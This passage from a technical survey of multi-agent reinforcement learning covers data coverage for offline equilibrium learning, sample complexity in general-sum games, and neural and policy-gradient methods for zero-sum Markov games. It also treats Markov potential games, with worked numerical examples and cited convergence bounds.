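A simulator also gives a stronger guarantee. Q-FTRL's policies are an approximate equilibrium from every initial state, whereas Nash-VI and V-learning guarantee this only from the state where episodes start. A learner that can only play the game gets no data about states that play cannot reach.

### What fixed data must cover

As the first section explained, fixed data must include equilibrium play and deviations by each player alone. Suppose a 50-by-50 matrix game has an equilibrium in which player 1 chooses the first row and player 2 chooses the first column. The data must then cover all of the first row and first column, or 99 of the 2,500 entries. The other 2,401 aren't needed because they occur only when both players deviate.

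In 2022, Qiwen Cui and Simon Du proved that in zero-sum Markov games, too, the data must cover what happens when either player follows its equilibrium policy and the other does anything else. With a single decision-maker, the data only need to cover an optimal policy. Cui and Du's algorithm uses pessimism, meaning that each player assumes the worst about actions with few records.

In *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data*, Freihaut, Viano and colleagues (2025) study a harder version in which the data contain the actions of experts playing an equilibrium, but no rewards. They construct a game with three states in which player 2 decides whether play moves from state 1 to state 2 or state 3. In state 2, the reward is zero. In state 3, the players face a version of matching pennies that is worth 1 to player 1, so an expert player 2 never goes there. A learner who imitates the experts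 therefore has no examples of how player 1 should act in state 3. Player 2 can exploit this by moving to state 3, even though that move would lose against an expert.

The number C measures coverage as the largest ratio of how often a relevant deviation visits a state to how often that state appears in the data. If a relevant deviation always leads to a state that appears in only 1% of the recorded episodes, C is at least 100. Every imitation algorithm needs at least order C/ε² records in some games, and copying the experts' action frequencies needs at most order H⁴S·max(A, B)·C²/ε². If C is infinite, no amount of data is enough in general. If the learner can instead ask the experts what they would do in states it chooses, order H⁷S³·max(A, B)³/ε² questions are enough, whatever the data cover.

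### General-sum games

In general-sum games, the number of samples and the amount of computation are separate obstacles. Suppose that an algorithm has estimated a game so accurately that every joint policy's value is within ε/4 of the truth for every player. An exact equilibrium of the estimated game is then an ε/2-Nash equilibrium of the real one, since both the value of the equilibrium and the value of a deviation can be off by ε/4. This argument doesn't depend on how the players' rewards are related. Liu and colleagues show that, for small ε, a number of episodes of order

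H⁴S² · A₁A₂⋯Aₘ / ε²

is enough to learn an ε-Nash equilibrium with m players, where Aᵢ is player i's number of actions. For two players, this is polynomial in S, H, 1/ε and the numbers of actions. But the algorithm still has to compute Nash equilibria of general-sum matrix games, and more data don't make that easier.

The number of samples is also a problem with many players, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially. Ten players with ten actions each have ten billion joint actions, although their action counts add up to only 100. Yakov Babichenko proved in 2014 that even in one-shot games with two actions per player, an algorithm must look up exponentially many payoffs in the worst case to find a certain kind of approximate Nash equilibrium. This kind is somewhat stricter than the usual one because players use only actions that are nearly optimal.

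Learning a coarse correlated equilibrium instead avoids both obstacles. With a simulator, Q-FTRL finds one using on the order of H⁴S(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε² samples. From play, V-learning needs on the order of H⁵S·max Aᵢ/ε² episodes, and the players need to communicate only once, when they receive a shared random seed to carry out the final policy. For ten players with ten actions each, the factor that depends on the number of actions falls from ten billion to 100 with Q-FTRL and to 10 with V-learning.

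V-learning can also find a correlated equilibrium, in which no player gains by deviating even after seeing the action that the shared signal recommends to it. This increases the number of samples needed by another factor of max Aᵢ. In zero-sum games, players can turn a coarse correlated equilibrium into a Nash equilibrium by randomising independently, each keeping its own action probabilities. This step fails in general-sum games, so these results don't provide an efficient way to find Nash equilibria there.

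### Games too large for tables

All these bounds grow with the number of states, so they are of little use for a video game or a pursuit through continuous space. Neural networks can generalise from the states they were trained on to similar ones, but the guarantees then weaken or disappear.

Nash-DQN is a neural version of Nash Q-learning for zero-sum games. Ding (2026) presents it in *Reinforcement Learning*, with tests on small Markov games and two-player video games. Its network maps a state to a payoff matrix with one entry per joint action, and training moves these entries towards the targets used in Nash Q-learning. A variant, Nash-DQN-Exploiter, also trains an opponent to look for weaknesses in the current policy.

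In a small game, one can measure a policy's exploitability exactly by solving for a best response to it. In a large game, one can instead fix the policy, train an opponent against it, and measure how much the opponent wins. This gives only a lower bound, because a better-trained opponent might win more.

*Simultaneous AlphaZero* (Becker and Sunberg, 2025) extends AlphaZero, which combines neural networks with search, from turn-based games such as chess and Go to zero-sum games with simultaneous moves and deterministic transitions. The algorithm needs a model of the game even after training, because it searches ahead before every move. Each node of the search tree is a matrix game, which the algorithm solves approximately by regret matching. An action's regret is how much more the player would have gained so far by always using it. Regret matching plays actions in proportion to their regret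 and ignores those with negative regret. At the edge of the tree, a network estimates the value of the remaining game. The network is trained on the search results.

The algorithm also trains networks to predict the regrets and average strategies that a search would produce, so that a new search can start from these predictions. Becker and Sunberg tested this on a small pursuit game with five steps, where they could compute the Nash gap, defined as the sum of the players' gains. After the same number of updates, the average gap was 0.150 when the search started from accurate predictions and 0.251 when it started from nothing. Predictions still helped when they were off by up to 0.1, but at 0.2 it was better to start from nothing.

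The only results reported for the full games are scores from matches between the programs. In the pursuit game, the complete algorithm beat search without networks by an average of 0.60 points, but a version with only the value network by just 0.05. In a game where one satellite tries to keep another in view, it beat the value-only version by 0.73, with a standard error of 0.30. As in the two-state example from the first section, such scores do not measure how much a best response could gain, so the exploitability of these programs in the full games is unknown.

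## Policy gradient methods for zero-sum games

Most of the methods so far compute values first and derive policies from them by solving a matrix game in every state. Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly. Each player repeatedly makes a small change to its own policy in the direction that improves its value fastest. A step requires no linear program, and a player doesn't need to know the opponent's policy or see its actions. The same kind of step works when the policy is a neural network, except that it adjusts the network's weights instead of the probabilities.

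Ideally, the players' current policies approach an equilibrium, a property called last-iterate convergence. Many algorithms, including V-learning, guarantee only that an average or mixture of all past policies is close to equilibrium.

The simplest version updates both policies at once:

x ← P[x + η ∇ₓV(x, y)] and y ← P[y − η ∇ᵧV(x, y)].

Here x and y are the policies of player 1, who maximises V, and player 2, who minimises it. The step size is η, and P replaces its argument with the nearest valid set of probabilities. A player who doesn't know the rules can estimate its gradient by playing episodes, and the resulting update makes actions more likely if they preceded high rewards.

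### Why equal steps cycle

In matching pennies, let player 1 choose heads with probability 1/2 + u and player 2 with probability 1/2 + w. Player 1's expected reward is 4uw, and a gradient step replaces

u by u + 2ηw and w by w − 2ηu.

This multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, u² + w², by 1 + 4η². With η = 0.1, the distance grows by about 2% per step. Players who start at a distance of 0.1 spiral outwards for about 80 steps, until one of them chooses the same side every time, and then keep circling. A smaller step size slows the spiral but does not reverse it.

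The average policies still converge in matrix games, by the regret argument from the previous section. That argument relies on the expected payoff being linear in each player's probabilities, which is not true in a Markov game.

### A value without concavity

The A/B game from the section on value iteration shows the problem. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, the value is

V(p, q) = [pq + (1−p)(1−q)] / [1 − (1−p)(1−q)/2].

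Suppose player 2 always chooses B. Player 1 gets 2 by always choosing B and 0 by always choosing A. Tossing a coin in every round gives player 1 only 2/3, which is less than the average of those two values, 1, so the value is not concave in player 1's policy. The value is also not convex in player 2's policy. If player 1 chooses A with probability 0.8, the value is 0.80 when player 2 always chooses A and 0.22 when player 2 always chooses B. When player 2 tosses a coin in every round, the value is 0.53, which is above the average of those two values, 0.51.

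In general, a function like this can have local peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck. Kalogiannis, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Zero-Sum Convex Markov Games*, use hidden convexity to explain why this does not happen here. When the opponent's policy is fixed, a player's value is linear in its state-action frequencies, which are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. In the example, where player 2 always chooses B, player 1's value is the expected discounted number of times it chooses B. The policy with p = 1/3 has frequencies halfway between those of "always A" and "always B", and its value is 1. A player who is not best-responding can therefore always improve steadily by moving its frequencies towards those of a best response.

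### Gradient domination

Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, turned this kind of structure into a convergence proof. They showed that zero-sum Markov games satisfy gradient domination for each player. For player 1, it has the form

(gain from a best response) ≤ C · max over x′ of ⟨∇ₓV, x′ − x⟩.

The maximum on the right is the largest gain from switching to another policy x′, as predicted by linear extrapolation with the current gradient. If this gain is small, the player is already close to a best response.

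The factor C measures how well the current policies cover the states. The gain from switching to a best response is a sum of one-step improvements, weighted by how often the best response visits each state. The gradient weights the same improvements by how often the current policy visits each state. C is the largest ratio, over all states, of the first frequency to the second. In the first section's corridor, random play almost never reaches the far end, so a reward there barely affects the gradient, and C is enormous. A starting distribution that covers every state limits C. If play starts uniformly over S states, C is at most S/(1−γ), or 100,000 for 1,000 states and γ = 0.99.

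Barakat deduces that if every policy visits every state, the stationary points, where neither player's gradient predicts a gain, are exactly the Nash equilibria. If the predicted gains are at most ε, the policies are a Cε-Nash equilibrium. With one player, gradient ascent finds a stationary point because the value keeps rising, but with two players no such quantity is guaranteed to rise, so the policies can cycle. The methods below differ mainly in how they prevent this.

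### Two step sizes

Daskalakis and colleagues make one player learn much more slowly than the other. In matching pennies, suppose player 2 adapts so quickly that it always plays a best response. Whenever player 1 plays heads with probability above 1/2, player 2 plays tails, and player 1's next step lowers that probability by η. Player 1's probability of heads therefore gets within η of 1/2 and stays there. Player 2 keeps switching between always playing heads and always playing tails, so it never gets near its equilibrium policy.

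In the general proof, the fast player also stays close to a best response, so the slow player in effect improves a single function, the payoff its policy guarantees. Gradient domination ensures that this function has no suboptimal stationary points.

For an error of ε, the theorem uses step sizes proportional to ε^10.5 for the slow player and ε^6 for the fast one. At ε = 0.1, the slow player's steps are about 30,000 times smaller, ignoring constants. The number of episodes is polynomial in 1/ε, the numbers of states and actions, the coverage factor and the effective horizon. Each player needs to observe only the states and its own actions and rewards, but the players must agree in advance which of them will be slow. Both occasionally play a random action to keep their gradient estimates from becoming too noisy.

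The guarantee applies only to the slow player and only on average: an opponent can expect to gain at most ε by exploiting a policy picked at random from that player's run. The last policy in the run may be worse. Finding a good policy for the other player requires a second run with the roles reversed.

Kalogiannis and colleagues obtain policies for both players from one run. They add a small penalty on one player's state-action frequencies, which makes that player's best response unique and keeps it from changing abruptly when the opponent changes policy slightly. The players then take turns updating, with different step sizes. At least one pair of policies in the run is an ε-Nash equilibrium after on the order of 1/ε⁶ iterations, or 1/ε^5.5 if one player takes many steps for each step of the other. These bounds hold even when gradients are estimated from samples. However, the last pair need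 not be an ε-Nash equilibrium, so the algorithm has to identify the best pair in the run.

### Optimistic steps

Optimistic gradient methods let both players use the same step size. Each player predicts its next gradient by assuming that the latest change will continue. If g is the current gradient and g′ the previous one, player 1's step is, apart from the projection,

x ← x + η(2g − g′).

In matching pennies, this small change makes the strategies spiral toward the equilibrium. With η = 0.1, their distance from it eventually shrinks by about 2% per step instead of growing by 2%, so it falls from 0.1 to 0.001 in about 220 steps.

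Extending the proof to Markov games is difficult because standard arguments require that the players' combined gradient step never points away from equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues construct a one-state game where it does. In the game's only equilibrium, both players choose their second action, but when both choose their first, the combined step points away from that equilibrium. A method closely related to the optimistic method still converged in their experiments, including on random games with several states, but they had no proof of convergence.

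Having several states adds another problem. The payoffs in each stage game depend on how the players behave later, so they change whenever the policies do. Wei, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Last-iterate Convergence of Decentralized Optimistic Gradient Descent/Ascent*, slow these changes down with a critic, a separate estimate of each state's value. In iteration t, for every state:

1. Build the stage game from the immediate rewards and the critic's values.
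2. Let both players take an optimistic gradient step in this stage game.
3. Move the critic's value towards the payoff of the current policies, with weight (H+1)/(H+t), where H = 2/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.9, the critic moves 17.5% of the way toward its target in the hundredth iteration and about 2% in the thousandth. The stage games therefore change more slowly over time, and each state increasingly resembles an ordinary matrix game.

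After T iterations, the Nash gap, averaged over the run, is of order √(log T / T). The last policies also converge, with a squared distance from the set of equilibria of order

S² / (η⁴C⁴(1−γ)⁴T).

Here C is a constant that relates the Nash gap in the stage games to the distance from equilibrium, not the coverage factor. It is small if players can be far from equilibrium and still lose little. If two actions differ in value by only 0.001, for example, C is at most about 0.0007, so the factor 1/C⁴ is at least about four trillion. The theorem also requires a tiny step size, with η below 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ for 100 states and γ = 0.9. In that case, even with C = 1, the bound falls below 1 only after about 10³⁸ iterations. The theorem proves convergence, but its bound is little help in predicting how long a real run will take.

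The two players follow identical rules, and neither needs to know what the other does. Each player needs the exact expected payoff of each of its own actions, or a good estimate of it. The players can estimate these payoffs by holding their policies fixed for a batch of steps and averaging the results, provided that play reaches every state in bounded expected time under all policies. The algorithm is also rational, meaning it converges to a best response if the opponent keeps playing a fixed stationary policy. Minimax Q-learning, an older method that applies Shapley's update to samples, is not rational, because it learns to play safely even against an opponent who makes obvious mistakes.

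### Entropy regularisation and its bias

Another remedy changes the game so that its equilibrium becomes easier to approach. In every state, each player receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of its policy, −Σ x(a) log x(a), which is largest when all actions are equally likely. If q(a) is the expected payoff of action a in the stage game, player 1 updates its policy by

x(a) ∝ x(a)^(1−ητ) · exp(η q(a)).

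The exponential term shifts probability towards better actions. The exponent 1−ητ, slightly below 1, pulls the policy back towards equal probabilities and damps the cycling. The policy stops changing when x(a) ∝ exp(q(a)/τ). If this holds for both players, with the sign of the payoff reversed for player 2, they are at a quantal response equilibrium. This equilibrium is unique even if the original game has many Nash equilibria.

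But it is not the equilibrium of the original game. For the first section's matrix with rows (0, 3) and (2, −1), the equilibrium probabilities are 0.5 for the first row and 0.667 for the first column. With τ = 1, the players choose these actions with probabilities of about 0.578 and 0.614, and their possible gains from deviating add up to 0.31. With τ = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.511 and 0.666, and the gains add up to 0.025. In a discounted game, the sum of the gains is at most

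τ (log A + log B) / (1−γ).

With 50 actions per player and γ = 0.9, this is about 78τ, so τ = 0.001 keeps the sum below 0.08.

Cen, Wei and Chi (2021), in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*, used optimistic updates of this kind to solve the stage games inside value iteration. Cen, Chi and colleagues (2022), in *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games*, removed the inner loop, so that players update their policies and a slower critic in every iteration. The last policies then approach the quantal response equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that each iteration reduces the error by at least a fixed percentage. Reaching accuracy ε takes on the order of

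S/((1−γ)⁴τ) · log(1/ε)

iterations. Choosing τ small enough that the bias stays below ε leads to a bound of S/((1−γ)⁵ε) iterations for an ε-Nash equilibrium, apart from logarithmic factors. Unlike the bound of Wei and colleagues, this one contains no unknown constant that depends on the details of the game.

The single-loop algorithm is simpler but has a weaker guarantee. For 100 states, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, its bound is 100 million iterations, while the 2021 method's bound of 1/((1−γ)³ε) is 10,000. Both methods require exact expected payoffs. If the whole game is known, value iteration can reach the same accuracy in 78 rounds, although each round requires solving every stage game exactly. The gradient methods are useful mainly when the players are separate or when solving the stage games is impractical.

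A fixed τ leaves a permanent error. Kalogiannis and colleagues observed this with their own penalty in repeated rock-paper-scissors with an extra, useless action. The amount a best response could gain fell quickly and then levelled off above zero, and with a larger penalty the method converged faster but to a worse result. Reducing τ during the run removes the bias but slows convergence, because the damping weakens as τ falls. Song, Lee and Yang (2023) report in *Can We Find Nash Equilibria at a Linear Rate in Markov Games?* that Sihan Zeng and others proved a rate of t^(−1/3) for one such method.

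### A linear rate to the true equilibrium

In matrix games, the optimistic method converges to a Nash equilibrium at a linear rate without regularisation. Song and colleagues were the first to achieve this for Markov games. The obstacle was the slow critic, which makes convergence possible from any starting point but averages over old values, so early errors fade only gradually. Using the exact values of the current policies works better near equilibrium. Far from equilibrium, however, these values change quickly, and in 2023 nobody had proved that the method converges from there without a slow critic.

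The algorithm alternates between the two versions because the players can't tell when they are close enough to equilibrium to switch to the fast one for good. It runs the slow version for 2 iterations and the fast one for 4, then 4 and 16, then 8 and 64, and so on. In the tenth round, it runs about a thousand slow iterations and a million fast ones. Eventually, the average policy from a slow phase is close enough to equilibrium for the fast phase to work. Later slow phases can undo some progress, but they are too short to undo much.

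The squared distance from the set of equilibria then falls in proportion to

(1 − cη²)^(t−D),

where c and D depend on the game, and D is the number of iterations before the guaranteed linear phase begins. D is proportional to at least 1/(η⁴η′²), where η and η′ are the step sizes of the fast and slow versions. For the first section's example, with two states, two actions per player and γ = 0.9, the largest permitted step sizes already make this expression about 10²⁴. The theorem therefore settles what rate is possible in the long run, not how to solve a game quickly.

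The guarantee applies to both players' final policies. Neither player has to know the other's policy, but both must follow the same schedule. In every iteration, each player must also receive the exact rewards and transition probabilities of the decision process it faces while the opponent's policy stays fixed. A player can't get this information from a few rounds of play.

### Fictitious play and decentralised Q-learning

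Some older learning rules use best responses instead of gradients. In fictitious play, each player assumes that the opponent draws its actions at random with the frequencies observed so far, and plays a best response to those frequencies. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that these frequencies converge to an equilibrium in zero-sum matrix games. The actions themselves can keep changing. In matching pennies, each player alternates between runs of heads and runs of tails that tend to get longer, while the overall frequencies approach one half.

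In a Markov game, players also need estimates of future values, and again the solution is to update these slowly. David Leslie, Steven Perkins and Zibo Xu studied a continuous-time version in 2020. The players continually shift their policies towards best responses in the current stage games, while the values used to define those games change at a slower and slower rate. Play in each state has time to approach the equilibrium of the current stage game before that game changes much, so the whole process behaves like value iteration and converges. Muhammed Sayin, Francesca Parise and Asuman Ozdaglar proved a similar result for fictitious play in discrete time, where the players' beliefs about each other converge to an equilibrium if play visits every state infinitely often. Players have to see each other's actions to form these beliefs.

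Decentralised Q-learning, which Sayin and others introduced in 2021, removes this requirement. In each state, each player uses the rewards it receives to estimate a value q(a) for each of its own actions a, and chooses actions with probabilities proportional to exp(q(a)/τ). The player also estimates each state's value, updating this estimate more slowly. A player can follow this rule without knowing that it has an opponent. With a fixed τ, the values end up near the equilibrium values, and they converge to the equilibrium values if τ falls to zero slowly enough.

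These guarantees are asymptotic, so they ensure that the error converges to zero but don't bound how quickly. Zaiwei Chen and others later proved finite-time bounds for related methods that use smoothed best responses.

### The best rates from a player's own rewards

Under bandit feedback, each player sees only the state, its own action and its own reward, so its estimates are noisy. Averaging over past policies can't remove this noise if only the last policy counts. *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics with Õ(T^(−1/4)) Last-Iterate Convergence in Bilinear Saddle-Point Problems* (2026) reports that earlier work ruled out last-iterate convergence for several of the most natural learning rules. Yang Cai and others gave the first last-iterate convergence rates in 2023, for both matrix games and Markov games.

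*Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026) gives the best known rate for Markov games. The table uses Zhang's comparison of bounds on the Nash gap, defined here as the sum of both players' gains. The last column omits constant and logarithmic factors.

| Method | What the guarantee covers | Gap after t steps | Steps for a gap of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
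| Wei and colleagues | Final policies | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Chen and others | Final policies, averaged over runs | t^(−1/8) | 10⁸ |
| Cai and others | Policies at every step | almost t^(−1/9) | 10⁹ |
| Zhang | Policies at every step | t^(−1/4) | 10⁴ |

Zhang's algorithm divides play into periods that end once play has left every state at least once. During a period, it works as follows:

1. At each step, the player adjusts its policy in the current state using the reward and the estimated value of the next state. A regularisation term, which grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, keeps the policy from changing too abruptly.
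2. The player also maintains a fast-moving average of what play from each state has been worth.
3. At the end of the period, it moves its value estimates a small, limited distance towards these averages and reduces the regularisation. If the averages are still far from the estimates, it reduces the regularisation more slowly.

Earlier methods used a single set of value estimates both to average out noise and to define the stage games. Zhang's algorithm separates these two roles, because the averaging should be fast but the stage games should change slowly. Gradually shrinking the regularisation to zero removes the bias it introduces. The players share no random signal and do not communicate, but both must run the same algorithm from the same initial estimates.

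The exponent 1/4 is essentially the best possible. *The Harder Path* (Côme Fiegel and others, 2025) proves a lower bound of order t^(−1/4) for players of matrix games who don't see each other's actions. Average policies can achieve t^(−1/2), so requiring the last policies to be good roughly squares the number of steps needed. With exact payoffs, the last policies of the optimistic method converge at a linear rate, which is faster than the known 1/t bound for its averages.

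The constants also matter. Zhang's full bound is of order

(A+B)(L+1)^(1/4) / ((1−γ)^(9/4) t^(1/4)),

where L is the longest expected time to get from any state to any other under any pair of stationary policies. With 50 actions per player, γ = 0.9 and L = 100, reaching a gap of 1 takes about 10¹⁹ steps. For a game with the same number of actions, 100 states and a horizon of 10, V-learning's formula in the previous section gives five billion steps, but its output is a mixture of old policies.

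V-learning also works in games where L is infinite. Neither Zhang's theorem nor the sampled version of Wei and colleagues' method covers these games. The corridor is one example, because players who always choose the action that leads back never reach the far end.

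## Markov potential games

In a Markov potential game, a single function, called the potential, increases whenever one player changes its policy to improve its own value. Players who improve one at a time therefore never return to an earlier joint policy, which makes equilibria much easier to find, even with many players. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, players who both follow their gradients can circle an equilibrium forever.

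### The potential

Leonardos, Overman and colleagues (2021), in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games*, define the class by requiring a function Φ, the potential, that satisfies

Vᵢ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) − Vᵢ(s, π) = Φ(s, (πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ)) − Φ(s, π)

for every player i, every state s and all policies. Each player's value is then Φ plus a term that depends only on the other players' policies. If all players receive the same rewards, their common value is itself a potential.

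The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has a potential even though the players' interests conflict. If both players cooperate, each gets −1, and if both defect, each gets −2. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Defecting instead of cooperating raises a player's payoff by exactly 1 whatever the other player does, so the number of defectors is a potential.

### Why a potential in every state is not enough

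*Gradient play in stochastic games* (Zhang, Ren and Li, 2021) repeats the prisoner's dilemma and adds a state that records whether both players cooperated in the previous step. The rewards are the same in both states, so each state on its own is a potential game, but the Markov game has no potential.

We can see this by changing one player's policy at a time until both players are back to their original policies. A potential would return to its initial value, so the gains players get from their own changes would have to add up to zero. Each player's policies include always defecting, always cooperating, and reciprocating, which means cooperating only if both players cooperated in the previous step. Play starts in the state that follows cooperation, and γ = 0.9.

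| Player 1 | Player 2 | Who changed | That player's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| defects | reciprocates | – | – |
| reciprocates | reciprocates | player 1 | 8 |
| reciprocates | cooperates | player 2 | 0 |
| defects | cooperates | player 1 | 10 |
| defects | reciprocates | player 2 | 9 |

The gains add up to 27. The transitions prevent a potential from existing because a player's current action influences the opponent's later actions. The example also satisfies conditions that a 2020 preprint by David Mguni gave as sufficient for a potential.

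In an example by Leonardos and colleagues, the rewards depend only on the state. Player 1 receives 2 in state 0, and player 2 receives 2 in state 1. The game stays in the same state if the players' actions match and moves to the other state otherwise. The players are therefore playing matching pennies over the next state, and no pair of deterministic policies is an equilibrium.

Conversely, a Markov potential game can contain a state that is not a potential game. Suppose two players play matching pennies, and in the next step each receives what the other won or lost, divided by the discount factor γ. Each player's two payments cancel out after discounting, so the matching pennies state does not affect anyone's incentives.

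### Conditions that are enough

If the rewards at state s form a potential game, each player i's reward is the sum of a common term φ(s, a) and a term uᵢ(s, a₋ᵢ) that depends only on the other players' actions. The Markov game has a potential if no player can influence the expected discounted total of its own uᵢ. This holds when all players have the same reward, since uᵢ is then zero. It also holds when actions do not affect the transitions.

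Zhang, Ren and Li describe a third case, in which each player has its own local state that only its own actions affect. In their example, several users transmit over one wireless channel. User i chooses a power aᵢ, which drains its battery, and achieves a data rate of

log(1 + gᵢaᵢ / (1 + Σ_{j≠i} gⱼaⱼ)) = log(1 + Σⱼ gⱼaⱼ) − log(1 + Σ_{j≠i} gⱼaⱼ),

where gᵢ measures the strength of the user's signal. The first term on the right is the same for everyone, and the second does not involve user i's power. Each user's policy may depend only on its own battery level. Otherwise, user i could influence the second term, because the others might react to the state of its battery.

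These conditions are restrictive, and there is no simple general test for whether a game has a potential. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) extends the idea to objectives that are not sums of rewards, which the next section covers.

### A deterministic equilibrium always exists

If a starting distribution gives every state positive probability, a joint policy that maximises the average potential over that distribution is an equilibrium, because a player who gained by deviating would raise the average potential above its maximum.

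Suppose a joint policy maximises the potential and player 1 randomises. We can replace player 1's policy with a deterministic best response. Player 1's value stays the same, because the old policy was also a best response. The potential therefore stays at its maximum, so the new joint policy is also an equilibrium. Repeating this for the other players makes every policy deterministic. In matching pennies, which is not a potential game, the first replacement would destroy the equilibrium, because the opponent could exploit the deterministic policy.

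### One decision process for all players

If the rules are known and all players receive the same reward, a single planner can choose the joint action in every state by solving an ordinary Markov decision process, which linear programming does in polynomial time. The optimal policy is deterministic, so each player can carry out its own part without a shared random signal. No player can gain by deviating, and no other equilibrium gives a higher value from any state.

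The drawback is again the number of joint actions, which for 20 players with three actions each is about 3.5 billion in every state.

If the rewards differ but the common part φ is known, the planner can maximise the discounted sum of φ instead. This also gives a deterministic equilibrium, though not always the best one for the players. Suppose two players repeatedly choose A or B. A player who chooses B gets 8 whatever the other does, and one who chooses A gets 10 if the other also chooses A and nothing otherwise. A potential for this game is 10 for A–A, 16 for B–B and 8 for a mismatch. The planner therefore chooses B–B, which gives each player a discounted total of 80 when γ = 0.9, although A–A is also an equilibrium and gives each player 100.

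### Taking turns

With many players, it is cheaper to improve one policy at a time. Start from any deterministic policies and let a player switch to a best response whenever this gains at least ε. Each switch raises the potential by at least ε, so the number of switches is at most

(range of the potential) / ε.

When no player can gain ε, the policies are an ε-Nash equilibrium. For N players with rewards between 0 and 1, the potential's range is at most N/(1−γ), since changing all policies one by one changes the potential by at most 1/(1−γ) each time. With ten players, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, there are at most 1,000 switches. To find each switch, the algorithm solves at most ten decision processes, one per player. These are small because the other players are held fixed, so each process compares only one player's actions.

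The players have to take turns switching to a best response. Suppose two players want to match, and one chooses A while the other chooses B. If both switch at the same time, they swap actions and still don't match, and this can continue forever.

### Nash-CA

Song, Mei and Bai (2021), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, turn this method into an algorithm that learns from play in games with a finite horizon H. Each round of their Nash-CA (short for coordinate ascent) works as follows:

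1. Play the current policies repeatedly to estimate every player's value.
2. For each player in turn, keep the others' policies fixed and run a single-player learning algorithm to find a nearly best response. Then play this response to estimate its value.
3. If the largest estimated gain is above ε/2, let that player switch. Otherwise stop.

If the two value estimates are each accurate to within ε/8, an estimated gain above ε/2 means a true gain of at least ε/4. The algorithm therefore stops within 4R/ε rounds, where R is the range of the potential. The total number of episodes is of order

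RH³S(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε³ + RH³S²(A₁ + … + Aₘ)/ε².

The formula uses the sum of the players' action counts instead of their product. For ten players with ten actions each, 100 states, H = 10, R = 100 and ε = 1, it gives about 10¹¹ episodes, nearly all from the second term. The bound for general-sum games in the section on learning gives 10¹⁸ episodes, and that method must also solve hard matrix games.

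Nash-CA returns deterministic policies. Its bound contains no coverage factor because its single-player learner explores deliberately. The bound is probably not optimal, since Song, Mei and Bai's lower bounds grow only as 1/ε². The players must also coordinate by agreeing on whose turn it is to learn, keeping their policies fixed while others learn, and comparing their gains.

### Independent gradient steps

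With policy gradient methods, all players can learn at the same time. Each player repeatedly takes the projected gradient step from the previous section, πᵢ ← P[πᵢ + η ∇Vᵢ(π)], where the gradient is with respect to that player's own action probabilities.

The difference between Vᵢ and the potential Φ does not depend on πᵢ, so both have the same gradient with respect to πᵢ. The projection P also acts on each player's policy separately. Together, the players' updates are therefore projected gradient ascent on Φ, although no player needs to know Φ or the others' policies. With a small enough step size, the potential rises at every step until the policies approach a stationary point. Gradient domination holds for each player, as in zero-sum games, so a stationary point is an equilibrium if play visits every state.

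Consider a game with one state and γ = 0.9 in which both players get 10 for A–A, 6 for B–B and nothing for a mismatch, at every step. The two deterministic equilibria are worth 100 and 60. If the players choose A with probabilities p and q, their common value is

V = 160pq − 60p − 60q + 60.

The slope in p is 160q − 60, which is positive only if q is above 3/8. If both players start with the same probability of choosing A, below 3/8, they drift to B–B and stay there. If both start at exactly 3/8, they don't move. This is a third equilibrium, with a value of only 37.5. It is a saddle point of V, so nudging both probabilities slightly in the same direction sends the players away from it.

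With a step size of 0.0125, players who start at 0.3 move to 0.225, 0.075 and then 0. This step size is small enough for the value to rise from any starting point. With a step size of 0.04, players who start at A and B swap actions forever, just as with simultaneous best responses.

The theorem of Leonardos and colleagues allows a step size of only

η = (1−γ)³ / (2NγA)

for rewards of size at most 1, where A is the largest number of actions. With rewards up to 10 this is about 0.000014, and the same run takes about 1,450 steps. The theorem's bound on the number of steps is 5.8 billion for an error of 1% of the best value.

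### Which equilibrium the players reach

Gradient ascent with small steps ends at the worse equilibrium when p + q is below 3/4, which happens 28% of the time if p and q are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In the earlier game where B always yields 8, choosing A is better only if the other player chooses A with probability above 0.8. Players who start by choosing A and B with equal probability therefore end up at B–B, worth 80 instead of 100.

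Zhang, Ren and Li prove that, unless the potential is constant, every equilibrium in which all players give positive probability to all actions is a saddle point. Strict equilibria, where any deviation causes a loss, are local maxima. One of their experiments has two players and two networks. The players earn rewards only when they are in the same network, and the reward is higher in the first. The game has 13 strict equilibria. Runs from different starting points ended at different strict equilibria, with different total rewards, and the Nash gap went to zero in every run.

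A small Nash gap therefore does not indicate how good the equilibrium is. In the A–A and B–B example, B–B remains an equilibrium when its reward is lowered from 6 to 0.01, although its value is then only 0.1. Restarting from several points and keeping the best result helps in small games, but only solving the joint decision process guarantees the best equilibrium when rewards are identical.

### Bounds on the number of iterations

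Ding, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*, change the gradient step. The ordinary gradient in a state is proportional to how often play visits it, so a policy changes very slowly in rarely visited states. Their method drops this factor and uses

πᵢ(· | s) ← P[πᵢ(· | s) + η qᵢ(s, ·)],

where qᵢ(s, a) is the player's expected value after action a, averaged over the other players' actions. In a state that accounts for 0.1% of the visits, the step is no longer a thousand times too small.

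The table compares the bounds for exact gradients or values. R is again the range of the potential, and C is a coverage factor, the largest ratio, over all policies and states, between how often a policy visits a state and how often play starts there. The example has two players with two actions each, 100 states, γ = 0.9, C = 10, R = 10 and ε = 0.1. Its figures for the gradient methods omit constant factors.

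| Method | Rewards | Order of iterations | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best responses in turn | any with a potential | R/ε | 100 switches |
| Projected gradient | any with a potential | C²SNAR/((1−γ)⁵ε²) | 4 trillion |
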